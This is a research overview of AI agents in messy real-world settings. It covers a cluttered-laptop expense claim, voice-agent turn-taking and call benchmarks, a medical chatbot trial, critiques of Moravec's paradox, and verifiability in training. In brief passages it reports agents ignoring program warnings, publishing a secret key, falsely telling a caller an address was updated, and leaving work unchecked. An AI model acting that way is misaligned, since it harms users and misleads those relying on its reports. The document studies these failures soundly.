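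A screenshot of the whole desktop shows only what is in front, which may not include the window an agent needs, so the agent has to choose which window to look at. In one of the researchers' runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was researching products on an Amazon page but took a screenshot of the whole desktop. It got the login page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, which was in front. In the same task, GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page directly.

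Lastly, people's own computers contain files, browser tabs and logins from earlier use, and the right document may be among others with similar names. If a login has expired or the agent lacks permission to open something, it cannot continue without the owner's help.

This list comes from engineering experience, and the report does not measure how much each difference matters. Benchmarks have begun to include some of these differences. OSWorld 2.0 changes the task partway through, and AgentHijack covers the screen with other windows. Leftover files and a busy owner are harder to reproduce, because a tester who sets up a realistic mess still knows what is in it.

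### One expense claim on two computers

Suppose Dana asks an agent to submit the expense claim for an April hotel stay. On a prepared machine, the desktop holds only hotel.pdf, a bill for $386. The browser is open and logged in to the company's expense site, which contains no other claims. The agent opens the bill, copies the amount into the form, attaches the file and submits the claim. A scoring script then checks for a single claim for $386 with that file attached.

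Dana makes the same request on a laptop that has been in use for three years. The expense site has logged Dana out. The agent does not have the password, so it has to ask Dana to log in. If it guesses, it may lock the account.

Once Dana has logged in, the site shows an unfinished draft for the April stay, with $412 in the amount box. The downloads folder holds three likely files:

- hotel.pdf, a bill for $412
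- hotel (1).pdf, a bill for $386
- hotel-final.pdf, a price quote for a trip in June

The two bills have the same dates and booking number. The second leaves out a $26 breakfast charge that the hotel removed after Dana complained. Dana had started the draft from the first bill and then forgotten about it.

An agent that finishes the draft because it looks nearly complete will claim $26 too much. One that picks the file with "final" in its name will attach a document for the wrong trip. One that starts a new claim with the correct bill will leave the old draft behind, and Dana may later submit it by mistake. The best course is to open all three files, compare them, correct the amount and attachment in the draft, and tell Dana what changed. If the agent could not tell from the bills which was later, it could look for the charge in Dana's bank records or ask.

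The clicking and typing are almost the same on both computers. On the laptop, the agent also has to work out which of several plausible inputs is right and recognize what only Dana can supply. But if it asks about every file, Dana might as well file the claim alone.

Clutter can also help. The old draft may contain the right account code, and earlier claims show how the company wants the form filled in. In OSWorld 2.0's expense task, the agent has to take the employee's details from a previous claim.

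Most mistakes on Dana's laptop would be as small as the $26 one, but some could be worse. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In another, an agent published a folder of code that contained a secret access key. A tester can wipe the machine and start again, whereas Dana could lose unsaved work or have to replace an exposed key.

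### Four tasks on real computers

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small trial of their harness on real Mac computers. The agent had four tasks: answering 125 questions in a spreadsheet, filling in a visa application from a set of supporting documents, looking up 22 snacks online to check them against a list of dietary restrictions, and comparing the prices of two Paris hotels across several websites and sets of dates.

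GPT-6 Astra finished all four. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max finished three each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash finished two each. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 35 steps per task, and the researchers estimated its cost at $18.29 per task. Qwen3.8-Max cost about $1.49 per task.

So the best agents can do substantial work on a real machine, including work on live websites that nobody had prepared for them. The trial is too small to say how often they would succeed, since the table of results counts one run per model on each task. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would still finish four tasks out of four in about 24% of such trials. (How consistently agents succeed when they repeat a task is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

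The trial was also tidier than Dana's laptop. The instructions for the spreadsheet and the visa form named the exact file and said it was on the desktop. The agent did not have to choose between near-identical files, and the researchers had created synthetic records for the applicant specifically for the task.

There was also no clean copy of the computer for comparison, so the failures do not show how much clutter affected performance. At least one error in the researchers' earlier runs had nothing to do with clutter. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a program for the spreadsheet that covered only 85 of the 125 questions, and it did not check whether it had missed any.

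## Casual conversation: timing, missing context and ordinary speakers

Conversation has even less written structure than a parking lot or a well-used laptop. Suppose Sam phones a voice assistant and says "I need to move my mum's appointment to, um," then pauses for a second before adding "not Thursday." The assistant has to recognize that Sam hasn't finished speaking. It has to know which appointment Sam means and remember it a minute later. It has to find out what Sam hasn't mentioned, perhaps that Sam will be driving, so the new time has to suit both of them. If it starts moving the optician's appointment and Sam says "no, the other one", it has to work out what went wrong and fix it.

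People do these four jobs all day without instructions. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on one or two of them at a time, often in customer-service calls or medical consultations rather than casual talk. A tester can check whether an order changed or a diagnosis was right, but has no comparable way to check whether a chat between friends went well.

### Deciding whether a pause is an invitation

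Many voice systems handle turn-taking with a turn detector, a small program that waits for a certain length of silence and then tells the main model to reply. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, explains that the detector can cut the person off by guessing too soon or make the reply feel sluggish by guessing too late. The alternative is a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time and so doesn't need a separate program to detect when a turn is over.

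In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested both designs on recordings of two people who received a topic card and chatted in person. Of 1,395 conversations, they kept the 176 liveliest, using measures such as how evenly the two people shared the speaking time. These contained about 26,000 pauses in the middle of a speaker's turn.

The researchers wanted pauses that a system might mistake for the end of a turn. They dropped those shorter than 0.6 seconds and those in which the listener said something, and an AI model then ranked the remaining candidates by how tempting they were. This left 427 pauses, from which they drew 300 at random for the main test. In every one, according to the labels, the listener had kept quiet and the speaker had gone on. (The labels are imperfect. When people listened to 20 of these pauses, they heard a murmur such as "mm-hmm" in seven.)

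Each system received the conversation so far and then heard the speaker pause and resume. Three rows of the table add up to less than 100% because the researchers put runs that returned no audio or only wordless sounds in a separate count.

| System | Design | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Full-duplex | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex | Full-duplex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
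| GPT Realtime (default setting) | Turn detector | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Turn detector | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | Turn detector | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The systems with turn detectors replied at almost every pause. Half of the pauses lasted less than a second, so the reply usually arrived when the person was already talking again. Grok Voice seldom broke into a pause, but only because it took a median of 3.9 seconds to reply.

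This result reflects the detectors more than the models behind them. Bastani and Modarressi note that the settings they tested request a reply whenever speech stops, so the models had no option to stay silent. A detector that waits longer, which OpenAI designed to use the person's words as well as the silence, did not help much. It stayed silent at 5% of the pauses where the researchers could compare it, and its replies typically began six seconds after the pause had ended.

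The full-duplex models held back more often but did worse in other ways. When the speaker had finished, Moshi produced no words 19% of the time. Both models were still talking at the 30-second limit in about nine out of ten runs, although a fault in the test equipment may have exaggerated this.

The test is harder than everyday talk because it uses the pauses where a system is most likely to interrupt, and a system that never spoke would score perfectly on them. The figures therefore show how the designs differ but not how often a caller would be interrupted. They also leave out GPT-Live, a full-duplex system that OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how systems handle pauses and interruptions. Speak, a language-tutoring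 company, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* reports that people also strongly preferred it to the company's previous voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. Voice systems probably improved more at timing than at any other job in 2026.

### Phone calls with noise, accents and interruptions

A customer service call is less casual than a chat, but a program can check the result. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks in retail, airline and telecom service, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting the customer's address. One AI model wrote the caller's side, and speech software read it aloud. The agent had to follow the company's policies and make the right changes in a database, which a program then compared with the correct final state.

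In typed chat, the text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. With clean audio (a caller with an American accent, no background noise and no interruptions), voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51%. Their rates fell to 26%, 35% and 38% with realistic audio, which added street and indoor noise, varied accents, and callers who interrupted, coughed or spoke to someone else in the room.

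The drop from 85% to 38% reflects a change of model as well as the switch from text to speech. GPT-5 can reason silently for as long as it needs, while a voice agent has to keep a conversation going. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the text model. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, completed 54% of the tasks in typed chat, only three points more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

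Only the comparison between clean and realistic audio changes the setting while keeping the agent and the task the same. Realistic audio lowered the score of Google's agent by 5 points and the scores of the other two by 12 to 14, or between 17% and 28% of their clean scores. Ray and colleagues then separated the causes by adding one kind of difficulty at a time to the 114 retail tasks.

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
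|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only one, while interruptions hurt Google's and OpenAI's agents most. xAI's agent scored four points higher with interruptions, but this is probably chance, since there were only 114 tasks. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the figures are a rough guide to how the agents would perform with real speakers.

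The agents also differed in how they took turns. OpenAI's replied to every turn but correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmms" and asides. Google's left almost a third of turns unanswered, and xAI's interrupted the caller nearly once per turn.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls to find out what went wrong. In 48 of them, the voice agents had mostly managed the same task with clean audio but not with realistic audio. Mishearing caused 16 of those 48 failures, and faulty reasoning caused another 16. Across all the calls, the most common obstacle was confirming who the caller was. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller spelled them out letter by letter, and then could not go any further. A human clerk would probably read the letters back or ask for an order number, so this is partly a failure to repair a misunderstanding. One agent told a caller that it had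 updated a shipping address when it had not.

Scores have since climbed steeply. Sierra, the company that led the work, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. A new xAI model that reasons before it acts accounted for 29 of those 37 points. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks, taken from Sierra's leaderboard that October. GPT-5 had scored about the same in text.

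The newest score is not strictly comparable with the older ones. GPT-Live-1 passes harder reasoning to a separate text model, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* notes that Sierra's default set-up for it includes extra instructions and a different setting for the simulated caller. There is also no clean-audio score for the same agent, so the newest result doesn't show how much noise and interruptions still lower its score. But the agent completes about 85% of its calls, so they can't be causing very many failures.

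Simulated callers are in some ways easier to deal with than people. Ray and colleagues describe theirs as more patient than real users, with a perfect memory. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people, including their hesitations and self-corrections, to test six systems on tasks that needed several steps. The best system completed 60% of the tasks in the spring of 2026.

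### Keeping track of what both sides know

Two people talking build up a shared record of what each has said and heard. Bastani and Modarressi tested a simple part of this by asking each system, after 30 to 120 seconds of conversation, about a specific fact that one speaker had mentioned in the first 30 seconds. The question came in the voice of the other speaker, so the system had to track who "I" and "you" referred to.

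The three commercial systems answered between 41% and 60% of these questions correctly. A text model that read the transcript answered 97% correctly, so the questions were reasonable. Sound quality doesn't explain the errors, because the commercial systems had received the earlier conversation as text. GPT Realtime correctly answered 95% to 98% of general-knowledge questions asked in the same way, which suggests that it also recognized the questions about the conversation but failed to retrieve the answers. Its score was about the same after 30 seconds as after two minutes, so it was not gradually forgetting.

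Moshi and PersonaPlex, which heard the conversation as audio, answered 17% to 22% correctly. They also failed most of the general-knowledge questions, so many of their errors were failures to answer at all.

Knowing what the other person has heard is harder. Suppose an agent is reading out five search results and the user interrupts after the second. The software may already have sent the audio for the fourth. If the agent assumes the user heard everything it sent, it will continue with the fifth.

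He and colleagues tested this with five commercial voice agents from 2026, in clean audio with a simulated user. The agents resumed their report 74% of the time on average after the user asked for a pause and came back, but only 49% of the time after the user broke in with a question, although every agent answered the question. GPT Live 1.0 left out 7% of the information after a question, far less than the others. Realtime 2 left out 80%, and most of the agents could not keep a report intact through an interruption.

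Agents also did worse when users changed their minds. Each of 20 scenarios had a plain version, in which the user made five requests and then waited, and versions in which the user changed something while the agent was working. The agents reported everything they should have in 80% of the plain conversations. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user wanted one result first, and 59% when the user added a sixth request. Having more to report explains some of the drop in the last version, but the agents did slightly worse even when a withdrawn request left them less to report. OSWorld 2.0 had reported the same weakness in computer agents, which kept following old instructions after a message had changed them.

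### Conversations with several people

When two people talk and one finishes speaking, it is usually the other's turn. With four people, a listener also has to work out whom the speaker was addressing. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents, each as the fourth participant in synthetic four-way conversations.

In one kind of task, three people argue over a question and then call on the AI assistant by name to settle it. Most agents replied nearly every time, but replying was always correct in these tasks, so this is weak evidence that they can judge when to reply.

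The other kind was a game for two teams, each with a leader and a follower. A follower had to respond when the other team's leader said a word and keep quiet when its own leader did. The agent played one of the followers. Guessing would give 50%, and the 12 agents scored between 46% and 53%.

Two further tests help to explain why. With only one human player, GPT-Realtime scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Live 68%, so they could more or less follow the game. When Shih and colleagues gave a text model the transcript, it scored 49% without speaker labels and 98% with them. The voice agents apparently could not tell the voices apart well enough, or could not use the difference to work out whose turn it was. Telling the agents that several people might be present did not improve their turn-taking in the game.

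This complicates the argument that structure is what matters. The players state the rules of the game in full, so it is more structured than most conversation, but the agents still failed because they lacked a skill. Conversation at a real dinner table requires the same skill and has no stated rules. Real conversation is also messier than the test recordings, which contained no overlapping speech. In a well-known collection of recorded meetings, about a quarter of the speech overlaps.

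### Drawing out what a speaker has left unsaid

The largest gap in performance between a tidy version of a task and a conversational one comes from a medical trial. The stakes are high because bad medical advice can kill, but the conversation has little structure. The patient doesn't know which facts matter, and the chatbot can't see the patient.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a trial in *Nature Medicine* with 1,298 participants in the UK. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Each participant imagined having the problem at home and had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any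 source they liked.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the control group.

The model and the medical problem were the same in both arrangements, so the loss of about 60 points in identifying conditions must have come from the exchange between person and machine. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots often mixed good and poor suggestions, and people struggled to tell them apart. The answers also changed greatly with small differences in wording, such as whether the user said a headache had come on "suddenly". A doctor would normally ask how it had started. Accuracy in choosing the right course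 of action fell by only about 12 points, partly because the models were not very good at that to begin with.

Participants caused some of the loss, since they could ignore a correct suggestion or remember the wrong one. They were also acting out a scenario, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more fully. But such a service would have users like these, who have no medical training and half understand a list of suggestions.

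The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with real people and the much better models now available. The closest newer study, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on 1,387 cases from medical examinations and journals. Each model diagnosed every case twice, once from a complete structured record and once by questioning a simulated patient who answered from that record.

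Every model was less accurate when it had to question the patient, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, from 64% to 25%. The questions were nearly always relevant, but the models collected only 10% to 37% of the items in the record and often stopped before using all their turns. Accuracy also differed by 7 or 8 points between patients who spoke as if they had the least education and those who spoke as if they had the most, although the facts of the case were identical.

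This supports the idea that newer models still have trouble drawing out information, but it has no human comparison, and a doctor might also do worse by interview than from a full record. It also cannot replace a new trial, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict how the models would fail with real people.

Models are better at asking in plainer situations. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gave models short typed transcripts and checked whether the next line was the right kind of move. If a user says "got it", for example, the model should accept that the topic is closed and not explain it again. The basic set includes repairs, such as rephrasing an answer that the user did not understand. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, made the right move in 85% of the basic cases and in 76% of a harder set, where it sometimes had to ask for missing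 details. Two even smaller models scored 91% on the basic set. Small models can therefore usually handle repairs in typed conversation, at least when the user states the problem outright. Sam asked the assistant to rebook an appointment, but people often do not state what they need, and it is also hard to train a model to meet a goal that nobody states.

### Small talk and the Turing test

A well-known result from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) seems to contradict much of this. Judges held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real human. They picked Llama 3.1 with the same instructions 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot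 from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Judges could raise any subject and were trying to catch the machine out, so it is fair to conclude from its success that typed small talk with a stranger is now easy for a well-prepared model.

The set-up removes most of what makes casual conversation difficult, though. A typed message ends when the sender presses a key, so the model doesn't have to judge from a pause whether the other person has finished. Strangers have no shared history to track, and five minutes is too short to build much of one. The judge doesn't need anything done, so the model never has to work out an unstated need. The persona also prepared the model for the conversation, and without it GPT-4.5 won only about a third of the time.

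As of late 2026, the best systems can handle routine calls from a single customer about as well as text models do. They are less dependable when a user interrupts a long answer with a question or changes a request halfway through. The systems that researchers have tested still have difficulty working out who is speaking in a group and finding out what a worried person has failed to mention.

People can also prefer talking to a voice system that completes fewer tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people hold live conversations with two unnamed voice systems about everyday errands, such as booking a dental appointment or ordering takeout, and choose the one they prefer. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is rated 1046 and completed 74.6% of its tasks, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025 is rated 944 and completed 89.4%. On a chess-style scale, the 102-point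 gap means people would prefer the Gemini model in about 64% of comparisons, even though it fails to complete its tasks more than twice as often.

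## Whether the pattern holds beyond chosen examples

Parking lots, personal computers and casual conversation make good examples because people do not expect a capable machine to struggle there. People rarely write about the many tasks at which machines do about as well as expected, so a pattern based on surprising cases may come from how people choose them. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised this objection to Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* in January 2026.

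### The missing tasks

Narayanan criticized the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. To test it, someone would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. He concluded that nobody had done this, although respected AI researchers repeat the paradox as fact.

In his view, it seems true because researchers find only two of the four possible kinds of task interesting. They like tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as soccer, because people's ability proves that the skill is possible. They also like tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because automating them is useful. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, get little attention, as do tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting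 hit songs or stock prices.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly over the four combinations:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 | 25 |
| **Hard for people** | 25 | 25 |

Call the top row *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

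(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The correlation runs from −1, when human and machine difficulty are always opposite, to 1, when they always match. Here it is (625 − 625) / 2,500 = 0, so knowing that people find a task hard doesn't help predict whether machines will.

If we drop the 25 tasks that are easy for both people and machines and the 25 that are hard for both, *a* and *d* become zero, and the correlation becomes (0 − 625) / 625 = −1. Every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, so the paradox appears to hold without exception.

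The same thing happens whatever the mix of tasks in the full set. If 40 tasks were easy for both, 40 were hard for both and only 10 fell into each mixed group, the true correlation would be 0.6, but dropping the 80 matching tasks would still give −1. Dropping only some of the matching tasks can also make the correlation negative. Starting from the even spread and keeping only five tasks from each matching group gives about −0.67.

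The usual examples therefore provide almost no evidence that tasks hard for humans are easy for machines, and vice versa. But Narayanan's argument does not show that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, because it includes no measurements of the tasks those examples leave out.

### The evolutionary explanation

Narayanan thinks researchers believe the paradox largely because it comes with an appealing story. Moravec argued in 1988 that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, and that reasoning is a thin layer on top that works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. He added that abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people have not yet mastered it. On this account, people see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. They find reasoning hard because they are bad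 at it, although it is "not all that intrinsically difficult".

One of Narayanan's two main objections concerns the evidence that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which solved problems like stacking blocks in a certain way. Narayanan replied that such programs work well only in narrow domains with complete rules, and go wrong on real problems. Reasoning about the wider world requires common sense, which believers in the paradox also consider hard for machines.

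His other objection, which he called speculation, is that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities underneath it. Moravec had already accepted that human reasoning depends on those abilities, so the two disagree mainly about whether a machine's reasoning must depend on them too.

The first objection counts against Moravec's way of sorting tasks but supports the claim about structure. Narayanan wrote that five or six decades of evidence show that a skill like reasoning can be easy or hard for AI depending on whether the domain is closed or open. A closed domain is close to what this report calls a structured setting. Someone can accept his whole case against Moravec's paradox and still expect a self-driving car to have more trouble in a parking lot than on a street.

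Erdil offered a more careful version of the evolutionary explanation, proposing that evolution refines a skill greatly only if the skill is old and being better at it brings a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Age alone is not enough, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Evolution could only have shaped the brain's design and the way it learns, because the genome is too small to store the skills themselves. Erdil estimated that the genome holds about 400 megabytes, compared with about 100 terabytes for the brain's connections.

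This version also explains why people misjudge difficulty. They tend to call a task hard if the best performers are far ahead of the average, but long selection leaves only small differences between people. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate a task earlier if the gap between average and excellent people, given equal training, is wide. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied this idea and three related ones to about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The sample is broad, but AI models assigned the scores and no system attempted the tasks, so the index is a set of predictions that someone could later test.

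Computer vision is an awkward case for Moravec's paradox. People used to cite it as a prime example of a skill too old and refined for machines to copy. Then, around 2012 and 2013, performance on tasks such as object recognition rose dramatically because researchers had begun to train neural networks on graphics processors. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Someone who trusted the paradox in 2011 would not have expected this jump, and Narayanan warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way.

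Erdil's version holds up better against this than Moravec's, because it allows more computing power and data to make up for worse algorithms. It also predicts the order in which AI gains skills, and vision did arrive decades after arithmetic. But it gives no dates, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a hard skill will stay hard for two years or thirty.

### Comparisons that hold the task fixed

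Choosing tasks selectively can make two unrelated kinds of difficulty look opposed. It cannot explain why the agent in the AgentHijack experiment completed fewer of the same tasks when pop-ups appeared, or why people using the chatbots in the medical trial named relevant conditions far less often than the chatbots did alone. Narayanan's objection does not apply to these comparisons because neither depends on how hard people find the tasks.

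Other evidence from the three cases is more vulnerable to selection bias. Agents that completed 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks did far worse on *OSWorld 2.0*, but some of the drop is because the designers chose longer tasks. The record of collisions with gates and chains leaves out the barriers that the cars avoided.

Selection can also affect paired tests, because researchers decide which disturbances to try and may not publish a test in which nothing changed. Some disturbances in AgentHijack did far more damage than others, so a different choice would have given a different average. These experiments show that an untidy setting can do a lot of damage, but researchers would need a random sample of the interruptions and gaps that people meet to learn how much it usually does.

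### Mathematics in 2026

New evidence also bears on Narayanan's view of AI reasoning. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended domains, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

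Mathematicians have no fixed rules for choosing which idea to try next, so these results are strong evidence against the view that machines reason well only in closed domains like chess. They are weaker evidence that machines can replace the experts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months. But most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

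Mathematics is also unusual among open-ended domains because a computer can check the answer. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Narayanan had suggested that a lack of verifiers might be the real limit on machine reasoning. The results fit that suggestion well but undercut the broader claim about scientific research. They provide little evidence about law, which has no such check.

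Lists of successes raise the selection problem again. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used a model to work on open problems and published solutions to ten, none of which had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a project that counted both successes and failures, although the mathematicians still chose which problems to try. A system called AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight.

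These results also moved tasks between groups. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was hard for both people and machines until November 2026. Any measured relation between human and machine difficulty therefore depends on when it was measured.

### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would begin with tasks that nobody had chosen for their relevance to AI. Researchers might message a few thousand people at random moments and ask what each was trying to get done, so the sample would include school forms and leaking taps as well as paid work. People and AI systems would then attempt the same tasks several times with the same information, and judges would score the results without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. Before anyone saw the scores, other raters would record how much of each task was written down.

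If the popular paradox were right, people would do worst on the tasks where machines did best. If structure matters, machines would do worse than people's results predict on the tasks with the fewest written rules. No published study appears to test both predictions, but one comes fairly close to testing the first.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. The raters judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. They also estimated how long each task takes a person, a rough measure of difficulty. Starting from the 60% average, a task that took ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. Longer tasks were a little harder for the models, which contradicts the popular paradox, but the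 time a person needs was a poor guide to which tasks the models would fail.

Success falls much faster with task length in software. Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed data from the evaluation group METR, mostly on programming and research tasks, and found a slope four times as large. From the same 60% starting point, a tenfold increase in length would cut success by about 26 percentage points. Even in software, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a range where length hardly mattered. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI systems rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two minutes and half an hour, where it hardly changed.

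The same direction appears in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) examines 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from an online collection. The systems failed more often on problems that had taken the fastest human solvers longer. On problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to only about 4.4 times as much generated text per correct answer.

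The choice of tasks can reverse the apparent relationship between what people and AI models find difficult. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families. They measured difficulty by response time for people and by length of reasoning for the models. Within a family, the two measures agreed well, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

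The reversal came largely from two families. Making 24 from four numbers took people the most effort and every model the least, while finding the shortest path through a maze took the models the most effort and people less than average. With only five families, replacing these two could have made the pooled correlation positive. This is Narayanan's selection effect in real data, and it suggests that asking for one overall correlation is a mistake, since people and models tend to agree about which of two mazes is harder but not about whether mazes are harder than sums.

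Evidence from language tasks is similarly mixed. *HUME* (2025) ranked 19 combinations of task and language by human score and by model score, and the two rankings correlated moderately (0.52). *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of research on marking short school answers, found that how well two human markers agreed did not predict how well a model would do. *CogToM* (2026), a test of whether models understand what other people know and feel, found that models and experts broadly matched on most kinds of question. But on one kind of question about perception, the experts agreed every time and the models scored below 30%.

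OSWorld 2.0 also measured human difficulty by time. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents, compared with 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. The easy tasks are the exception, since few of them were also easy for agents.

None of these studies rated how structured the tasks were, and the broadest removed most of the variation in structure. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. Every prompt had to contain all the information needed, so the models never had to find a file, ask a colleague or notice that the instructions had changed. Legal tasks still had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, which fits Narayanan's doubts about legal reasoning but rests on only 600 ratings. Researchers could test the effect of setting by giving the same models the same tasks with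 only the information a worker would have at the start.

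## What structure gives a system: stated goals, quick checks and repetition

If structure matters, it probably helps a system in three ways, either while the system learns or while it works. A definite test of success lets a system practise without anyone watching. Standard rules make the same situations recur, so few are new. Quick checks reveal mistakes while the system can still undo them.

### One round of practice

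Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to do whatever earned it. In one round of training on Dana's expense claim, the software makes eight identical copies of the prepared computer, and the agent files the claim once on each. The scoring script then checks each claim.

Suppose three of eight attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other five fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.375, so each success scored 0.625 above average and each failure 0.375 below. The software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the choices in the three successes more likely and those in the five failures less likely. This also makes any pointless clicks in the successes more likely, but pointless clicks turn up in failures too, so over thousands of rounds their effects roughly cancel. The software then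 wipes the machines and starts another task.

Now suppose the task is to tidy Dana's downloads folder so that Dana can find things. The agent produces eight arrangements, and no script can determine which is best. Dana has to review each one, which might take five minutes, and might rank them differently the next day. Reviewing eight attempts at each of a thousand such tasks would take Dana about 670 hours. If a script could check them at half a second each, it would finish in 67 minutes.

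Developers do train models on human judgement. They usually collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model to predict the rest. The agent then trains on these predictions, including any mistakes in them.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalized this difference. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far less time to check than to do. Others take far longer to check, such as proposing a diet, which anybody can do in a few seconds, though finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and listed five properties that make a result verifiable. The table applies them to Dana's two tasks.

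| Property | Filing the expense claim | Tidying the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes | No, since people file things differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, about five minutes |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with more judges |
| The check tracks real quality closely | Mostly, though the script would pass a claim in the wrong expense category | Loosely, since Dana gets tired |
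| Results can be ranked from better to worse | Not from one attempt, which passes or fails | Yes |

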